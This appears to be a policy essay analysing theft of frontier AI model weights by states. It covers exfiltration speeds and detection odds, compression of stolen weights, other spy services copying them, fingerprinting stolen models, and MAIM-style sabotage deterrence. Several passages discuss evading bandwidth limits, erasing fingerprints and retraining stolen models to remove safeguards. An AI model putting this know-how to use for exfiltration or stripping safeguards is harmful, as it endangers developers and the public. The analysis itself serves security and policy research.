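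Passive acquisition, such as listening on a cable, is better suited to discovering a theft of weights than to obtaining a working model. The weights are so large that a transfer can last for weeks, which gives a collector plenty of time to notice it. But their size also makes a complete copy harder to capture. A collector that begins recording an hour into the 22-hour transfer has already missed about 5 per cent of the model and needs the thief to send it again, because even a stolen decryption key couldn't restore the missing pieces. The collector also has to capture the pieces on every route, store them and decrypt them.

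Covert copying from the thief's own machines has a different problem, because the collector has to go unnoticed until it finishes. Brown and colleagues use a simple model of this for thefts from a laboratory, and it applies equally well to thefts from a thief. If there is a fixed chance *p* each day that somebody notices, the chance of finishing a copy that takes *T* days is

(1 − *p*)*ᵀ*.

The last column below assumes that *p* is 1 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration.

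| What the collector copies | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 1 TB | 22 hours | 93 days | 39% |
| The model compressed 8 times | 125 GB | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 89% |
| The model compressed 50 times | 20 GB | 27 minutes | 1.9 days | 98% |
| An exploit | 100 KB | Under 0.01 seconds | 0.8 seconds | Almost 100% |

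The compressed sizes come from Brown and colleagues' claim that thieves could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100. That assumes the original weights take two bytes each, and the factor is half as large if they take one. Companies can compress a model only so far because it must still run quickly in everyday use, whereas a thief can accept a file that needs repair before it works properly. The researchers replaced groups of weights with the nearest entries from a short list of typical values, corrected some of the remaining error in the same way, and later trained the damaged model a little more to recover its performance.

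This worked well on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At just over one bit per parameter, its accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test fell by only 1.6 per cent, and the repair used about 0.01 per cent as much text as the original training. A model with 7 billion parameters did less well. At about one and a half bits per parameter it scored 48.5, compared with 34 for an existing compression method and about 70 reported by the model's developer for the uncompressed version. The researchers had given it much less repair training, which may explain part of the gap. For larger models they measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, so nobody knows whether a trillion-parameter model would still be useful after being compressed to a fiftieth of its size.

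Compressing the weights would let the first thief move them out of the laboratory faster, leaving less time for anyone to intercept the transfer. But a collector could also copy the smaller file from the staging server faster. Like the first thief, the collector would then have to repair the model, and would need to know how it had been compressed.

Model weights are large, so defenders can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. Anthropic began doing this in 2025. RAND recommends building such limits into the hardware at security level 4, though its experts argued heatedly about whether they work and how much they interfere with legitimate use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that if a leak takes days or weeks, the laboratory's staff may have time to detect it and step in.

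A thief state could set the same limits on data leaving its own cluster, possibly more easily than a laboratory could. At roughly six bytes per English word, 1 Mbit/s carries about 20,000 words of answers a second, enough for several thousand people reading at once. A laboratory with millions of customers, many of whom want images, sound or video, has to let out far more data.

Slow copying also reduces what the collector gains. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. If a stolen model were that far ahead of what the collector already had, taking 93 days to copy it would use up nearly half the lead.

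### Taking over the thief's foothold

A collector could take over or share the first thief's implant in the laboratory, as Turla did with Pakistani implants in Afghanistan, and steal the weights directly from their original owner. This would suit a service that couldn't break into a well-defended laboratory but could break into the thief's command-and-control server.

A foothold such as an implant on an employee's laptop might not lead to the weights, though, particularly if the laboratory follows RAND's advice and lets authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. The first thief may have spent months getting past such obstacles, and the collector would have to repeat the work or find the necessary passwords on the thief's server.

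Two thieves in the same laboratory would also interfere with each other. If only 1 Mbit/s can leave without attracting attention and they share it equally, each needs 185 days to copy the model instead of 93. If both send at the full rate, the traffic doubles and the laboratory is more likely to catch them. A patient collector might prefer to let the first thief finish, then copy the model from a server that the laboratory's defenders aren't monitoring.

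### How weights differ from exploits

The NSA may have lost exploits to Chinese hackers by using them, but running a stolen model doesn't expose its weights in this way. If a state uses the model to write deceptive emails or look for flaws in software, its targets see only the model's output. They could in principle train another model on that output, but known distillation campaigns needed huge numbers of answers to chosen questions. Brown and colleagues mention research that recovered the exact final layer of a model through its public interface, but that layer is a small part of the model, and a spy service wouldn't give its targets an interface to query.

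A partial copy of a model's weights is also much less useful than a partial copy of ordinary stolen data. A collector with half of a stolen inbox can read half of the emails, but half of a model's weights don't make a model that is half as good, because each layer works on the results of the one before. Brown and colleagues likewise assume that an incomplete copy is worth far less than a complete one.

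An incomplete copy could still reveal something about how the developer built the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, that weights can disclose some of the techniques used to create them. They consider this know-how harder to protect than the weights because it is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The thief state's engineers would have to write down what they learned about running and improving the model. Those notes might be no bigger than an exploit and as easy to copy. A state with strong laboratories of its own might want the notes more than the weights.

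The third difference is that a frontier model needs specialised chips that many states can't easily buy, while an exploit runs on almost any computer. Even China has only about a sixteenth of the United States' AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. But running one copy of a model takes far less computing power than training it did. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 TB of memory, just enough to hold the example model, so a few such servers could run it for a small number of users. Scarce hardware would be more likely to limit how widely a collector could use the model than to prevent its use, and would matter most to a state that wanted to run thousands of copies at once.

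### How many people and machines have to touch the weights

These differences make weights easier to keep than exploits, but only while the thief state doesn't use them. To use them, it needs engineers to get the model running on whatever chips are available, researchers to study and retrain the model, and administrators to maintain the cluster. Another service could target any of these people or their computers.

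RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people in a laboratory should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could be secure only if very few people had access, perhaps in the low tens. Others thought restricting access that much was unnecessary, impractical or not worth it. RAND suggests that restricted interfaces could ease the problem, and a thief state could use them too. One guarded cluster could answer queries from many agencies without giving any of them the weights.

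The agencies might not accept this. An intelligence service may not want another part of the government to see its questions, and a military unit may want a copy that works when the network doesn't. A company that wants to retrain the model would probably need the weights too. Suppose that each site holding a full copy has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing it to another service, and that the risks are independent. With one site the yearly risk is 5 per cent, but with ten it is

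1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and real sites would not be equally secure. The risk could grow faster than this if later copies went to less careful organisations.

### What the contractor leaks show

Leaks from Chinese hacking contractors offer some evidence of how a state's stolen data can spread. In February 2024 somebody posted hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked for the Chinese government, on GitHub, including contracts, product manuals, staff chats and lists of stolen data. One spreadsheet listed 3 TB of call records from a South Korean telephone company, three times the size of the example model. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers, alleging that the company sometimes hacked on its own initiative, then sold or tried to sell the data to at least 43 bureaus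 of China's security and police ministries.

If stolen weights passed through a market like that, the central government might not know how many copies existed. But the leaked files mostly described the stolen data and contained only samples of it. They show that i-Soon couldn't keep its own records secret, but not that another service took the 3 TB. Employees also complained about low pay in their chats, and a government would have good reason to keep its most valuable secret away from such a company.

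In November 2025, news reports described a leak of more than 12,000 documents from Knownsec, a Beijing security company larger than i-Soon, including hacking tools and lists of foreign targets. A better established contractor may therefore have been no safer than i-Soon. But some press accounts of the Knownsec files list the same 3 TB of call records that appeared in the i-Soon leak. The data may have passed between the two companies, or reporters may have confused the two leaks. Until someone settles this, the i-Soon leak is the stronger evidence.

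Neither leak involved AI weights. A more recent article, Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*, describes a highly coordinated Chinese ecosystem that shares AI capabilities. It notes that Chinese hackers can already use capable domestic models with public weights. The state could therefore give its contractors those models for ordinary work and keep a stolen one for a few important tasks.

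### Why an isolated programme might do better

A government could keep the weights in one building, on a network with no outside connection, and admit only a small group of vetted people. RAND recommends something close to this for level 5, along with eight independent layers of security. Commercial laboratories find it hard to go that far because customers expect to reach their models over the internet at any time, but a thief state has no customers to serve. It can also impose rules that a private company's employees might refuse, such as the limits on travel and communication that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect at the higher levels of protection. They think some of the strictest measures may not be feasible without government help, which a state programme has from the start.

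Isolation can't protect the weights in transit, since they still have to leave the laboratory and cross networks that others can watch. Another service could copy them from a staging server without getting into the building. Isolation also prevents many of the uses that made the weights worth stealing. Hackers working elsewhere couldn't query the model directly, and companies couldn't build on it without sending their own people inside.

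Separate networks can be breached too, as the Agent.btz worm at the Pentagon and Pho's years of taking NSA files home showed. RAND's level 5 includes strict rules to stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. The programme would depend heavily on those rules, because limits on network traffic don't stop someone from copying files to a portable drive, and a pocket-sized drive can hold 1 TB.

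## What a state could do on finding stolen weights in a rival's network

An intelligence service that breaks into a rival state's cluster or staging server might find a very large file that seems to be an AI model. Nobody has publicly reported such a discovery, so most of what follows about weights is inference from older cases and from how models work.

The service's interests depend on who made the model. If an American laboratory made it, the US government gains almost nothing from another copy, since the laboratory still has the original, but it urgently needs to know about the theft. A third state without a leading laboratory would value the copy most, and news of the theft would be useful to it mainly as something to trade with the Americans.

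### Recognising a stolen model

If the thief hasn't changed the file, anyone with the original can check whether the two match. But the thief's engineers will probably convert the weights for their own chips, compress them or train the model further, all of which change the numbers. Researchers have therefore looked for fingerprints, which are features of a model that survive such changes and that unrelated models don't share.

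*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes fingerprints that a developer plants from those that researchers discover in a finished model. A developer can plant a fingerprint by training the model to answer a secret string of random text with a particular reply. If a suspect model gives the same reply to that string, it probably descends from the developer's model.

Other fingerprints come from the weights themselves, which a model stores in large tables of numbers called matrices. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) uses the standard deviation of each matrix, which measures how widely its numbers spread around their average. For a matrix with *n* numbers *w*ᵢ and average *m*, it is

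σ = √[ Σ(*w*ᵢ − *m*)² / *n* ].

The paper claims that the pattern of these values remains recognisable after further training. It also argues that Pangu Pro MoE, a Huawei model, may derive from Qwen-2.5 14B, which Alibaba had released for anyone to download. A statistical resemblance alone doesn't prove that.

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) fingerprints a model using the singular values and eigenvalues of some of its matrices. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches data in different directions. A thief might disguise a matrix *W* by rotating it or reordering its rows, with matching changes elsewhere so that the model still works. This changes the numbers in the file but not the singular values, because *UWV* has the same singular values as *W* whenever *U* and *V* are rotations or reorderings. Zhang and colleagues report that the fingerprint also survives further training,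 the removal of some weights, and storage at lower precision. It is unclear whether it would survive the extreme compression that a thief might use.

These methods were mostly meant for copyright disputes, but they would suit an intelligence service too. A laboratory could give its government a short list of standard deviations without handing over the model. Each matrix has its own standard deviation, so a service that had captured and decrypted only part of a transfer might still recognise the model, even though it couldn't run it.

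A third state has no original weights to compare, but it could put the same questions to the laboratory's public service and to the model it found. *CoTSRF* (2025) describes one such method, which compares how two models reason step by step and reports a match if the difference falls below a threshold. A model trained on another model's answers might reason like it too, so the test could mistake distillation for theft.

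The published error rates are hard to apply here. Zhang and colleagues report significantly fewer false positives than earlier methods. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports no abnormal false positives, but its experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. Even a low error rate could mislead a service that checks many models. Suppose it checks 200 models, one of them stolen, with a test that catches 95 per cent of stolen models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It should expect about two false alarms, so a flagged model would have only about a one in three chance of being stolen.

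A thief might also try to remove the fingerprint. *EverTracer* (2025), which tests whether a model has memorised particular training text, notes that researchers have not yet systematically studied how well someone could deliberately erase that text. A collector inside the thief's network may have better evidence, such as the hackers' messages or a record of the file arriving from the laboratory. The fingerprint would then confirm what the service already suspected.

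### Watching, warning and copying

| Option | Precedent | For the original owner's government | For a third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | The NSA read UN data as Chinese hackers stole it | Shows how the rival uses the model | Leaves time to copy it, or a later one |
| Warn the laboratory | The Dutch warned the Americans in 2014 | Helps protect the next model | Could earn a favour |
| Copy the weights | Turla copied Iranian hackers' files | Adds little | The main prize |
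| Expose the theft | Britain and the US exposed Turla in 2019 | Supports sanctions or charges | Usually little to gain |
| Damage the copy | Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges | Delays the rival | Delays the rival, but may end its own access |

A service that keeps watching could learn which agencies use the model and whether engineers are retraining it for a particular purpose. Waiting is harder for the original owner's government to justify than it would be if the thief were stealing somebody else's email, because the thief may still be inside the laboratory and could take the next model too. A third state doesn't put its own models at risk in this way by waiting.

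A warning is most useful while the thief is still copying the weights out of the laboratory. An incomplete copy is almost useless for running the model, so cutting the connection could defeat the theft, much as the Americans kept cutting off Cozy Bear's servers during the State Department breach. After the transfer, a warning can't undo the theft, but it still lets the laboratory find the weakness, change passwords and protect its next model. The laboratory would also know to expect better attacks on its public service, because someone with the weights can search privately for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards.

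Like the INTOLERANT agencies, a state that found stolen weights would risk losing its source if it warned the victim. The decision should be easier when the victim is a domestic company and the secret is worth billions. An ally that found the weights would have to consider that Dutch help became public after American officials talked.

A third state could also copy the weights first and warn the laboratory afterwards. It would then have the model and the laboratory's gratitude, and its rival would be under suspicion. The Americans could not easily tell whether their informant had kept a copy.

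The original owner's government would gain little from copying the weights, though if the thief had retrained the model, the changes might reveal what the thief wanted it to do. A small sample of the weights might be enough to fingerprint the model, with less risk of discovery than copying the whole file.

### Exposing or damaging the copy

Exposing the theft could justify sanctions and would warn other laboratories, but the theft would be hard to prove. The thief is unlikely to let outsiders test its weights, and a government that published its evidence would probably reveal that it had been inside the thief's network. China has already rejected American accusations of distillation, and would presumably reject an accusation of theft too.

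Every other intelligence service would also learn from an announcement that the weights exist outside the laboratory and roughly where to look for them. Exposing a group like Turla, by contrast, mostly helps victims defend themselves.

Stuxnet is a precedent for sabotage, but its effect was limited. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the AI safety research institute MIRI, critiques a plan to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. It puts the damage from Stuxnet at about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit, and adds that developers can replace a tampered model with an earlier copy. Recovery is even easier with stolen weights, because the thief doesn't have to repeat any training and needs only one intact copy.

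A quieter method would be to alter the weights so that the model makes mistakes in certain kinds of work, as fast16 did with engineering calculations. The thief could detect the change if it compared the file with a backup. Damaging the chips that run the model would probably cause a longer delay, especially in a country that can't easily buy more, but it would also be a more serious attack.

### Why newer models matter more than discovery

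When Microsoft patched the flaw behind Jian, the Chinese copy of an NSA exploit, the exploit stopped working on updated computers. A laboratory can't disable stolen weights with a similar patch, because the model runs on the thief's own machines and changes to the laboratory's version don't affect the copy. Recalling the weights would mean finding and deleting every copy, including any on drives in a safe.

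Stolen weights lose value as other models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If that gap held for a model stolen on its release day, the thief could have downloaded a comparable model for free about four months later.

Epoch compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The statistical test favours open models because it counts them as having caught up if they score higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the data. If Epoch required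 a strictly higher score, the lag would be six months.

Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, though by its own account its data are imperfect.

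The lag for a particular skill can differ from the average. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag in hacking and other cyber skills was six to seven months in October 2026. A spy agency might care more about that figure than about the general index.

The estimate also leaves out models that laboratories haven't released, which are probably what a thief would most like to steal. If someone steals a model three months before its release, the four-month lag becomes seven months, and the lag in cyber skills becomes nine or ten. The index doesn't measure the benefit of removing safeguards either. A closed model may refuse to help a customer with an attack, but someone who has the weights can train it not to refuse. This gives the thief an advantage over the closed model's customers, but a smaller one over users of an open model, who can do the same.

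A stolen model can still do harm after newer ones are released, for example by writing deceptive emails or looking for flaws in software that nobody has updated. The thief does lose its advantage over everyone else, but more slowly if it can steal the laboratory's next model too.

### Whether the weights would spread to other states

There are reasons to think that if one state stole the weights, several would soon have them. A frontier model is valuable to almost any government, and intelligence services often go after the same targets, as the six groups on the "Magnet of Threats" did. The United States, Russia and China have all stolen from other hackers and lost material to them. States with weak AI programmes may be especially motivated. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) speculate that Russia, for example, might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting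 its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

However, the thief would probably guard the weights closely, and a collector would need the hardware to run them. A slow, covert copy could also take three months, which would use up most of a four-month lead.

The word "soon" makes the claim harder to defend. Suppose again that each site with a full copy has a 5 per cent chance per year of losing it. The chance that at least one of *n* sites loses it within *t* months is

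1 − 0.95^(*nt*/12).

| Sites with a full copy | Within 4 months | Within 7 months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 16% | 26% | 40% |

A determined service might do much better than the assumed 5 per cent. But even a state that is likely to lose the weights eventually may keep them to itself for as long as they give it a large advantage. The table also counts the first loss to any one service, and the weights would have to be lost more than once for several states to get them.

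A third state may not need to steal the weights from the thief. If one service could get through the laboratory's defences, another probably could too, without having to find the thief's copy. Several states might then have the weights through separate thefts. States with little need for the latest model could wait for an open one.

Fourth-party collection therefore seems more likely to spread the knowledge that a state has stolen weights than to give several states working copies while the model is still ahead of its competitors. The main exception would be a thief that gave copies to many agencies and contractors. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, and one well-documented case could change it.

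### Deterrence that relies on watching rivals

Knowing what a rival has can matter even to a state that doesn't want a copy. In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. Rivals would therefore sabotage any attempt to gain such control, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and perhaps missiles. Expecting this, states would hold back. But this deterrence works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time to stop it.

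Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies can reliably track a rival's AI progress, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and data centres are easiest to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much, and the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that needed comparatively little hardware. Progress might also come too fast, or in too many laboratories at once, for spies to follow. A state that misjudged a rival's progress could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

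Stolen weights would make this problem worse. A state that steals a finished model doesn't have to build the data centre that trained it, so a rival counting chips would underestimate what that state could do. A collector inside the thief's network might find the model and test it directly. But Arnold also points out that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing secrets to overtake it. A state that finds an intruder on the cluster holding its weights can't easily tell which the intruder intended.

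MIRI sees a circular problem. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but they need something like inspections to know when to make the threat. Arms-control agreements could solve this, but rivals would have to accept them first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that intelligence services will spy on AI projects anyway, so it is better to have agreed warnings and inspections as well. They propose acting when a rival's AI systems start doing AI research without human help. They expect superintelligence to take months or years from that point, which would leave time to respond.

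The older cases support the claim that services will spy on each other regardless of any agreement, but they give less reason to trust the spies' conclusions. The Americans took months to understand the Dutch warning about the Democratic National Committee. A state would need much clearer intelligence before deciding to sabotage a rival's AI project.

Analysts also disagree about how far ahead one state could get. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one. How much a theft matters depends partly on who is right. If progress stays fairly steady, newer models will overtake stolen weights within months. If a stolen model could do AI research on its own, the thief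 might use it to build the next one, and it would be a mistake to wait for the stolen weights to lose their value.

The threat of sabotage might not deter a determined state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would still slow the project and push it towards safer methods. But sabotaging the project would not disable any copies of its weights that others had already stolen.

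MAIM also discourages states from protecting AI projects so heavily against sabotage that rivals see it as an escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if such protection stopped cyberattacks from working, only the threat of missiles would remain. But many defences against sabotage also keep thieves out, so a project that stays open to sabotage is probably easier to steal from.

Some researchers at RAND prefer approaches that depend less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, so that a country could withstand a rival's lead without winning the race. For stolen weights, this would mean fixing software flaws and preparing for attacks as if a rival already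 had the model. A government could start doing this without knowing whether anyone had stolen the model.
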